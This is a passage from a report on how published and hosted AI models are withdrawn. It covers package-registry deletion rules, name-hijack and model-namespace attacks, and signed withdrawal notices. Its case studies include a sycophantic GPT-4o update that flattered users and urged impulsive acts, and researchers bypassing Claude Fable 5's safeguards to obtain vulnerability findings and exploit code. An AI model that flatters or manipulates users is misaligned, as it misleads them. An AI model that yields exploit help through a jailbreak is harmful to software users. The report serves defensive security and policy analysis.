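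npm now lets owners delete a new package within 72 hours if no other package in the registry depends on it. After that, the package must also have a single owner and fewer than 300 downloads in the past week. Under this rule, the example publisher could not have deleted version 1.1 on 12 May, 63 days after its release, if the model was at all popular. The rule protects users from losing a package they need, but it also prevents owners from deleting the flawed releases that have spread furthest.

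PyPI lets owners delete anything at any time. Woodruff and Challande (2024), in *PEP 763*, proposed a 72-hour limit on deletions there too, with exceptions for pre-releases and for PyPI's administrators. *PEP 763* lists several disruptive deletions, including that of a package called codecov in April 2023. Its owners had long marked it as deprecated, but many users missed the warnings because their automated systems had buried them in logs. The owners then published a new release but did not restore the old ones, so anyone who had pinned an old version still got an error. Woodruff and Challande withdrew the proposal in September 2025 because Python's proposal process did not seem the right place to set PyPI's policy.

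Deletion also makes it harder to investigate an incident. Woodruff and Challande point out that outsiders may not be able to tell whether a well-meaning owner deleted a release or an attacker did so to hide evidence. If the example publisher deleted every copy of version 1.1, independent researchers could not test how far its flaw extended or whether derived models shared it. There are still good reasons to delete some releases. A commenter in the discussion of *PEP 763* mentioned releases that accidentally include passwords or personal data, where a warning label would not help.

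Even a deleted file may remain available. CERT.at's *Lock the Ghost* (2026), by a researcher at an Austrian computer emergency team, describes a test on PyPI's trial site:

1. The researcher uploaded a package and made another project depend on it.
2. uv, a fast installer for Python, wrote a lock file, which records the exact version of everything a project needs. uv's lock file also includes a direct web link to each file.
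3. The researcher deleted the package and tried to install the project on a clean setup without using uv's cache.
4. An ordinary installation failed because the package was no longer in the index. Installing from the lock file succeeded, because PyPI had removed the index entry but kept the file.

The researcher tested four installers with lock files, and only uv skipped the index in this way. The last genuine release of a package called umap was downloaded over 1,000 times after 1 January 2026, although its owner had removed it about two months earlier. Most of those downloads came through uv's lock-file command. CERT.at suspects that few real projects depend on removed files, but has not measured how many do. The researcher argues that repositories should move files removed for security reasons to a separate place for research, with some protection against accidental use. A model hub could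 do the same with version 1.1.

### When deletion frees the name

On PyPI, deleting a whole project lets anyone register its name. The security company JFrog called the takeover of such names Revival Hijack. According to The Hacker News (2024), JFrog estimated that attackers could take over 22,000 packages, counting only those with more than 100,000 downloads or more than six months of activity. Computer Weekly's *PyPI loophole puts thousands of packages at risk of compromise* reports that someone had already used the technique against pingdomv3, a package linked to a website-monitoring service.

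After the author of the umap package deleted it from PyPI, a new owner took the name and uploaded a file under the same version number as the old release. PyPI never accepts the same filename twice, but the original author had uploaded only the source code, so the new owner could upload a different type of file. CERT.at notes that a lock file with hashes protects users until they regenerate it, when they could lock in the attacker's file.

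npm is stricter about versions than about names. According to npm's *Unpublishing packages from the registry*, nobody can reuse a version number, but it blocks republishing under a deleted package's name for only 24 hours. Denbraver recommends never reusing a name.

A model's address on Hugging Face begins with its owner's name, so a stranger can take the address if the owner's account is deleted, but not if only the model is. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, the Unit 42 research mentioned earlier, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) looked for models that Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms still offered after the owners' accounts were gone. For each platform, they registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model containing code that opened a connection to their servers. When they deployed the models, they gained access to the machines running them. They also found thousands of open-source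 projects that referred to models whose owners' names anyone could register.

A deleted account is harder to notice if the publisher first moved its models to a new one. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address, and the redirect keeps working after the deletion, so users see no error. If an attacker then registers the old name and uploads a model at the old address, users get the attacker's files instead.

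Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning each model to a commit hash. This works here because the attacker controls a new repository, not the hub, and that repository does not contain the old commit. They reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose owners have disappeared and blocks their deployment. In September 2025, Saraf and Balassiano still considered the underlying risk unsolved. A publisher that withdraws a model should therefore keep its account and leave a notice at the old address, even if it deletes every file.

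### Yanking, retracting and deprecating

Most package repositories prefer to label a bad release and leave the files in place. Woodruff and Challande compared thirteen repositories and found that nine restricted deletion and nine offered some form of label. Python, Go and npm each apply the label differently.

In Python, the owner of a release can withdraw it by yanking it, which means marking it in the repository's index, with a reason if they choose. Python Packaging User Guide's *File Yanking* requires installers to ignore a yanked release if any other version meets the user's requirements. If a person tries to install a file that has already been yanked, the attempt should fail as though the file did not exist. If a computer is following an instruction written before the yanking, the installation should go ahead. An installer may allow yanked releases for exact version pins or for lock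 files, and should then show a warning. It may also refuse to install yanked releases at all.

In the programming language Go, an author can withdraw, or "retract", a release by adding a line to a settings file named go.mod and publishing that file in a newer version. According to Go's reference documentation, the tools read retractions only from the newest version, so the author must publish a new version even if there is no repair. That version can also retract itself. In May the example publisher could have released a version 1.1.1 that contained only a retraction of both 1.1 and 1.1.1. A user who then asked for the latest version would have received 1.0, as the publisher wanted.

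Anyone who already depends on a retracted version still gets it. Go's public proxy server also keeps its own copies. Binet (2021) asked in *how to purge invalid tags from GOPROXY?* how to remove some unwanted versions, and Jay Conrod replied that this is usually impossible because other people's programs may need them.

npm uses the term deprecation. The owner writes a message, and npm prints it whenever somebody installs the release. npm's *Deprecating and undeprecating packages or package versions* strongly recommends this over deletion.

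| | Python: yank | Go: retract | npm: deprecate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the mark is stored | In the repository's index | In a newer version of the same package | In the registry |
| User who asks for the newest version | Gets another version | Gets another version | Can still install it, with a warning |
| User who pinned the marked version | Usually gets it, and should see a warning | Gets it, and sees a notice only on checking for updates | Gets it, with a warning |
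| Can the owner also delete the release? | Yes | Not from the public proxy | Only under strict conditions |

All three systems favour users who have pinned a version, assuming that a release that has worked so far will keep working. That is reasonable for a package that fails to install on some computers, but much less so for version 1.1 of the example model, which works normally until somebody phrases a dangerous request in the right way. The company that pinned 1.1 in April after careful testing would see at most a line in an installation log, and the codecov case shows how easily people miss those.

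Users of a marked release may also have no newer version to move to. According to *Deprecation of packages and releases in software ecosystems* (2021), a study of npm, nearly a third of the packages that had deprecated only some of their releases offered no later replacement. A model publisher's notice should therefore name the version to use, even if it is an older one.

Python's rules forbid mirrors from copying a yanked file without its label, but a malicious mirror can remove the label anyway. PyPI had not finished adding TUF signatures to its index by February 2026, so a client could not detect the missing label. In Go, a proxy that withholds a module's newest version also withholds the retractions listed in it.

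### Advisories and signed status statements

A security advisory, such as the National Vulnerability Database entry about go-tuf, is a public notice that describes a flaw and lists the affected versions. Advisories spread through databases, mailing lists and news reports, so the owner of one mirror cannot easily suppress them. They also reach people who have had the release for months, as long as they know what they are running. CERT.at advises companies to scan their lock files as well as the shorter lists of software that developers write by hand. A company that keeps models in an unlabelled folder would first have to find out which version each one is.

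An advisory does not stop anyone from loading the model. Somebody has to read it, decide that it applies and replace the files.

A signed status statement is a withdrawal notice that software can act on. For version 1.1, it might contain the digest of the manifest, the word "withdrawn", the date, the reason and an instruction to use 1.0. The publisher signs the statement separately when it withdraws the release, so the March signature doesn't need to change. Anyone can pass the statement on, because clients check its signature, not who sent it.

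A withdrawal notice needs a signature because an attacker could use a forged notice to carry out a rollback. In July, an attacker who could forge notices could claim that version 1.2 was dangerous and tell users to return to 1.1. Careful companies would then install the flawed release themselves, and the attacker would not need to replace any files. The notice also needs a number or date so that clients can tell which notice is newer, because a release's status can change more than once. Version 1.0, for example, was superseded in March and became the recommended version again in May.

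An attacker can still withhold the statement, so the publisher has to decide what clients should conclude from silence.

### Bad releases or good standing?

A publisher can post a list of withdrawn releases. The client downloads the list, computes the digest of its model's manifest and refuses to load the model if the digest is on the list. At 32 bytes per digest, 10,000 withdrawn models would take only 320 KB, and one list could cover every model on a hub. Because the client downloads the whole list, it does not reveal which models it uses.

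Suppose the chatbot company's loader fetches the list at every start, and one day the list does not arrive. If the loader carries on, an attacker who blocks the connection can keep the company on version 1.1 for as long as the block lasts. If the loader stops, the attacker can no longer hide the withdrawal, but can shut down the chatbot. An ordinary fault in the publisher's server could also shut it down, and would affect users of every model, including models with nothing wrong.

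The publisher can instead sign short-lived statements that particular releases are still good, and the client loads a release only if it has an unexpired statement. Suppose the publisher signs a statement for each endorsed release at 08:00 every morning, valid for 24 hours. At 13:00 on 12 May it decides to withdraw version 1.1 and signs no more statements for it. An attacker can replay that morning's statement for 19 hours, as with a TUF timestamp. From 08:00 on 13 May, no client with a correct clock will load 1.1, even if the attacker blocks every message from the publisher. The publisher continues to sign daily statements for version 1.0.

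The main difference from TUF is that a TUF client usually checks at download time, whereas this client checks whenever it loads the model.

Outages remain a problem, and the publisher faces the same trade-off as when choosing the lifetime of a TUF timestamp. If it signed a statement every day and each was valid for seven days, clients that always hold the newest statement could keep working for at least six days during an outage, but an attacker could hide the May withdrawal for 163 hours.

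| Rule | Publisher's server is down | Attacker blocks messages | Somebody converted the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of bad releases; load if the list is missing | Loads | Loads 1.1 | Loads |
| List of bad releases; stop without a recent list | Stops | Stops | Loads |
| Statement of good standing required | Stops once the statement expires | Stops once the statement expires | Stops unless the copy has a statement of its own |

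The right choice depends on what the model does. A company whose chatbot can change customer records might prefer an outage to running an unsafe model. The engineers on the ship described earlier need an assistant that works without a network, so stopping the model would usually be worse than the risk of running an unsafe one. A company can also set different rules for different actions. For example, its software could refuse to install a model without a recent statement, but let an installed one run for three more days while it alerts an engineer.

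Requiring good standing gives the publisher a great deal of power. If it goes out of business or stops supporting old customers, every copy of its models stops loading, even those with no fault. People who choose downloadable models to avoid depending on a supplier are likely to object, and their objection may be the strongest practical argument for lists of bad releases.

### Why a list of hashes misses converted copies

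A hash identifies an exact sequence of bytes, not a model. If the list contains only the digest of version 1.1's manifest, a user who edits the model card changes the manifest, and the digest no longer matches. The publisher can avoid this by also listing the digest of each weight file, which the edit doesn't change.

Saving the model again also defeats revocation by file digest. A user might split one large weight file into five smaller ones or store the same weights in another format. The weights and the flaw stay the same, but all the file digests change. The publisher could instead define a digest over the weights themselves, taken in a fixed order regardless of how they are divided among files. This digest would stay the same if the format changed, but software would have to read the model's structure to compute it.

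A digest of version 1.1 would not match a quantized copy, because quantization changes the numbers. The publisher could quantize version 1.1 itself, using the popular tools and settings, and add the digests of the results to the recall list. Ten common settings and five versions of the conversion tool would add 50 digests, or 1,600 bytes, per release. Liu and Tsai's byte-for-byte reproductions show that this can work when the settings are known, but converters seldom record them fully, so the publisher would often have to guess.

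No list of hashes can cover every retrained copy, because further training has unlimited possible results. Anyone holding a copy can also evade the list by changing one weight slightly. For honest users, a record of each copy's origin works better, because a client can look up the original's status. The publisher still may not know whether a retrained copy has the flaw, since the extra training might have removed it or made it worse.

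### Where software can refuse a withdrawn model

A check is easiest to add in a download tool, where it protects new users. It does not affect copies already on disk, and the uv experiment shows that a tool can bypass the index altogether.

A company can also check models at a central registry. JFrog's *Hugging Face Repositories* explains how to make Hugging Face's library fetch models through the company's own server. If an administrator blocked version 1.1 there, new downloads through that server would fail for everyone. However, the setting that directs downloads to the server is on each user's machine, so an employee could change it back. Copies brought in on a disk would also bypass the server.

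The loader, the program that reads the weights into memory, can detect withdrawn copies that were cached or arrived on a disk. To do this, it has to hash the files at each start, which takes minutes for a large model unless it uses a faster method such as Sentry's.

In a Kubernetes cluster, an admission check such as Sigstore's operator can apply one rule to many machines before a program starts. The operator does not yet have a rule about withdrawn models.

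None of these checks affects a model that is already running. A separate program would have to compare the running models with the publisher's statements, say every hour, and either alert somebody or restart the service with another version.

Every check also works only if whoever controls the computer cooperates. Someone who refuses can use a different loader, remove the check from an open-source one, set the clock back or disconnect the machine. Trusted hardware could have prevented this if the publisher had distributed only encrypted weights and given the decryption key only to approved programs, but version 1.1 went out as ordinary files. Withdrawal can therefore protect a company from an outsider who wants to misuse its chatbot, but it has little effect on someone who keeps version 1.1 because it answers dangerous requests.

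## What happened when model releases were withdrawn?

A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers without anyone else's cooperation, because users only send requests and receive answers. If it has published the weights, it has to persuade people to stop using files they already have. The table compares two withdrawals of each kind.

| Model | Release | Withdrawal | Who acted | Effect on users | Public copies afterwards |
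|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, hosted | 24–25 April 2025 | 28–29 April 2025 | OpenAI | Moved to the previous version automatically | None |
| Claude Fable 5, hosted | 9 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | Anthropic, under a US government order | Requests failed until 1 July | None |
| WizardLM-2, published weights | 15 April 2024 | Within about a day | Microsoft | Official download disappeared | Yes |
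| Stable Diffusion 1.5, published weights | October 2022 | Late August 2024 | Runway | Usual download address stopped working | Yes |

### OpenAI's return to an earlier GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, updated the GPT-4o model that ChatGPT used. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company gives these dates:

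1. On Thursday 24 April it began the rollout, and on Friday it finished.
2. By Sunday 27 April it had concluded from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended.
3. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the worst effects.
4. On Monday it began moving everyone back to the previous version. This took about 24 hours, because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

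On Tuesday Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that all free users were back on the old version and that he hoped paying users would follow later that day, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. Nobody had the faulty version for much more than five days, and users did not have to do anything to remove it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

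A publisher of weights would find the system prompt change the hardest step to copy. OpenAI could change the instructions for every conversation at once while it was still preparing the full rollback. The publisher of version 1.1 could post a better prompt in May, but each company would have to find and install it.

OpenAI's tests had not caught the sycophancy. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

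ChatGPT used the name GPT-4o before, during and after the episode, so users could not tell from the name which version was answering them. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later promised to announce even subtle changes. A signature on the weights would not have helped, since ChatGPT users never receive any files to check. They had to rely on OpenAI's statements about both the update and the return to the older version.

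### The order against Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive work.

Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to both. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

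Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) uses unnamed sources to reconstruct the events of Friday 12 June. Officials spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said the government gave it 90 minutes at 1 pm to take both models down and did not explain the threat. Anthropic left them running. It received a formal letter at 5:21 pm, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

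The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national anywhere could use the models, and it threatened civil and criminal penalties. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported these terms from a copy that Bloomberg News had seen. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

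The software developer Willison (2026) recorded when Fable 5 stopped working by running a script that sent it a greeting about once a minute. It answered shortly before 9:58 pm Eastern time and failed to respond at 9:59. That was 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived and about seven and a half hours after the informal deadline.

### What the users' software received

Willison's script received a 404 error, the code web servers use when they can't find something. The accompanying text said that Fable 5 was unavailable, recommended Claude Opus 4.8 instead and linked to Anthropic's statement. Of these four cases, this came closest to a machine-readable withdrawal notice, but a program could tell from the code only that its request had failed. The withdrawal and the recommended replacement appeared only in an English sentence, so a program that checked just the code could have mistaken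 the withdrawal for a misspelled model name.

Several cloud companies also sell access to Anthropic's models, and Anthropic asked one of them, AWS, to revoke access for all users in all regions. IsDown, a service that collects cloud providers' status notices and passes them on to customers, reproduces the AWS notice in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) but lists it as a "minor" outage in northern Virginia. An engineer who relied on that label could have waited for the model to come back instead of switching to another.

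Anthropic put a suspension notice for human readers at the top of its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). People looking for the model were likely to land there, so the notice served the same purpose as one at the address of a deleted repository.

Anthropic had never published Fable 5's weights, so once the withdrawal took full effect at 10 pm, no attacker could have supplied the model from a mirror or kept a customer on it.

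### Did the reason justify the withdrawal?

Anthropic complied but called the order a misunderstanding. It argued that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for "recalling a commercial model" that hundreds of millions of people could use. Its staff tested whether other models could reproduce what the Amazon researchers had got from Fable 5. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models they tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Anthropic's much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, attackers could still get from other models whatever they lost when Fable 5 was removed.

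Anthropic had a stake in that result. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, also told Axios that the government's response seemed out of line with the report, though she had received her copy from Anthropic. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios that the company had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed it or paused access.

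The government's fullest public account came in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), testified to a House committee. He denied that a phone call had prompted the order and said it was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He did not give the evaluation's findings in the reported testimony, so outsiders cannot compare them with Anthropic's tests.

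Whichever side was right, the case shows a problem with signed withdrawal notices, because the publisher would have had to sign a statement it believed was wrong. A government has no key that model users' software trusts, so it must either compel the publisher to sign or persuade users to trust a second key. With a second key, officials or anyone who stole it could disable any model whose users trusted it.

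### How Fable 5 returned

The government eased its restrictions in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex to his letter (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The exemption also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). The model with fewer safeguards returned first, but only to a short list of customers.

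On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his announcement, in which he cited the bureau's evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day, 19 days after the suspension, and said the cloud platforms would follow as quickly as possible. According to the broadcaster DW, Lutnick's letter listed promises by Anthropic, including one to detect and address security risks proactively.

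Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often. When it blocks a request, the service notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8.

The company says it changed the safeguards around the model and does not mention changing the weights. A digest of the weights might therefore have been the same on 12 June and 1 July, even though the service had changed. People who run open weights at home could leave out a repaired filter.

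Restoring a model also allows an attack that the version 1.1 example does not include. Suppose Fable 5 had been downloadable, and Anthropic had signed a "withdrawn" notice on 12 June and a "current" notice on 30 June. An attacker could have kept sending the "withdrawn" notice in July to stop companies from using the restored model. An expiry date on each notice would limit how long this attack could work, as it does for a TUF timestamp.

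### WizardLM-2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5

In April 2024 a research team at Microsoft published WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and removed the weights within about a day. The team said on social media that it had accidentally skipped toxicity testing, a required step that checks how readily a model produces abusive text. It said it would publish the models again once the test was done.

People who had already downloaded the files uploaded copies to Hugging Face under their own names. The licence on the largest model, Apache 2.0, allows anyone to redistribute it, so the team had little legal basis for objecting to those copies. There was no signed notice or other signal that software could act on. A user who later found a copy could learn that Microsoft had withdrawn the original only from the news or a remark by the uploader.

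Microsoft withdrew the release because a test was missing, not because of a known flaw. This report classes the release as withdrawn, but an accurate notice would have had to explain that nobody had yet established whether the model was unsafe. A status column with only "current", "superseded" and "withdrawn" would have left that out.

Runway, a company that makes AI video tools, removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its Hugging Face account in late August 2024 without explaining the decision in detail. The image generator was nearly two years old and widely used, and many programs and tutorials contained its address. Programs that tried to download it from that address began to fail. Volunteers soon uploaded the files to a new address, and developers updated their software to use it.

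People whose downloads failed could tell that something had changed, but not whether Runway considered the model dangerous, had a legal problem or simply no longer wanted to host it.

Neither release could have used OpenSSF's signature format for models, which dates from 2025. If both had, every copy that kept the original files would still pass the check, as version 1.1 does. That would help someone who wondered whether the volunteers had tampered with Stable Diffusion 1.5. For WizardLM-2, a successful check would have attached Microsoft's name to a release that Microsoft no longer wanted anyone to use.

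In these two cases, removing the model from the official page did not end distribution, even when the publisher acted within a day. The cases provide little evidence of how many people stop using a model after its publisher removes it, because nobody can count the private copies and the publishers did not ask users to delete theirs.

### Who can order a withdrawal in the United States?

Three of the four developers made their own decision. The order to Anthropic was the exception, and its legal basis is disputed.

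Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, with which BIS tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), he relied on two provisions: one that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and one that concerns items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The order applied to every foreign national, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using these grounds so broadly.

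It is also unclear whether answering a foreigner's question counts as an export. The government's critics can put the argument like this:

1. Under the rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export only if the company *releases* the technology.
2. A release reveals the technology itself, for example by handing over source code.
3. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and gets a reply, without seeing the weights, the code or the design.
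4. Therefore, giving foreigners access to Fable 5 is not an export, and the order exceeded the department's powers.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that the government would probably attack the third step by arguing that access leaks the technology through distillation, in which somebody asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. The essay responds that the rules already cover a similar case. Giving a foreign national in the United States the machine-readable version of a program does not count as an export, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

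Past practice also supports the critics. Mayer Brown cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treat remote use of cloud software as outside the controls. It also cites a bill in Congress that would give BIS power over remote access. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The controls ended a week later, so the legal question may remain open after this dispute ends.

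Harvard Law Review's essay argues that giving someone the weights is probably a release, because the weights are the technology. The government would therefore have a stronger case for stopping a company from sending unpublished weights abroad than for stopping it from answering prompts. After publication the position reverses, because the rules exempt software already in wide circulation. An order to the example publisher on 12 May could at most have made it take version 1.1 off the hub, two months after it became available to download worldwide.

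The letter's main advantage was speed. Kessler testified that BIS did not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, as it would for an ordinary licence decision. But users could not check the government's reasoning, because the letter was private until Bloomberg published it on 16 June, four days after the models went offline. Members of Congress from both parties questioned whether the agency should rely on such measures when it could write general rules.

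Kessler also told them that companies now know the bureau has tools to limit a model's distribution if they ignore the procedure in a presidential order of 2 June. The voluntary procedure lets developers share a model with the government up to 30 days before release. For models that people can download, a check before release is far more useful than an order limiting distribution afterward.

### Recall and withdrawal in the EU AI Act

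Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has its own definitions of "withdrawal" and "recall". A withdrawal is any measure that aims to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. A recall is any measure that aims to get a system back from those who deploy it, take it out of service or disable it. Under these definitions, taking version 1.1 off the hub would be a withdrawal, and getting the chatbot company to stop running it would be a recall.

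Both definitions describe what the measure aims to do, so a provider's recall could arguably still count if it reached only some of the copies. They also refer to AI *systems*. The Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system when somebody adds other parts, such as a user interface, so the chatbot is a system and the weights on the hub are a model.

Article 20 covers providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. If a provider has reason to think its system breaks the Act's rules, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate. It must also inform the distributors and, where applicable, the deployers and importers. These duties take effect later than the rules for general-purpose models, which include most large language models.

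Under Article 93, the European Commission can directly ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its obligations, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Before the Commission makes a request, its AI Office can open a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make the provider's promises binding. Under the 2024 text, the Commission gained its enforcement powers over these providers in August 2026. It can fine a provider that ignores such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

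None of these articles specifies a technical channel for reaching people who hold the weights. The Act does not require a signed status notice, a list of withdrawn digests or a client that checks either one. A company that hosts its model can satisfy a recall request by refusing requests to the model, much as Anthropic did to carry out the US order. The example publisher could delete version 1.1, tell the hub and write to the customers it knows, but it has no list of the people who downloaded the files.
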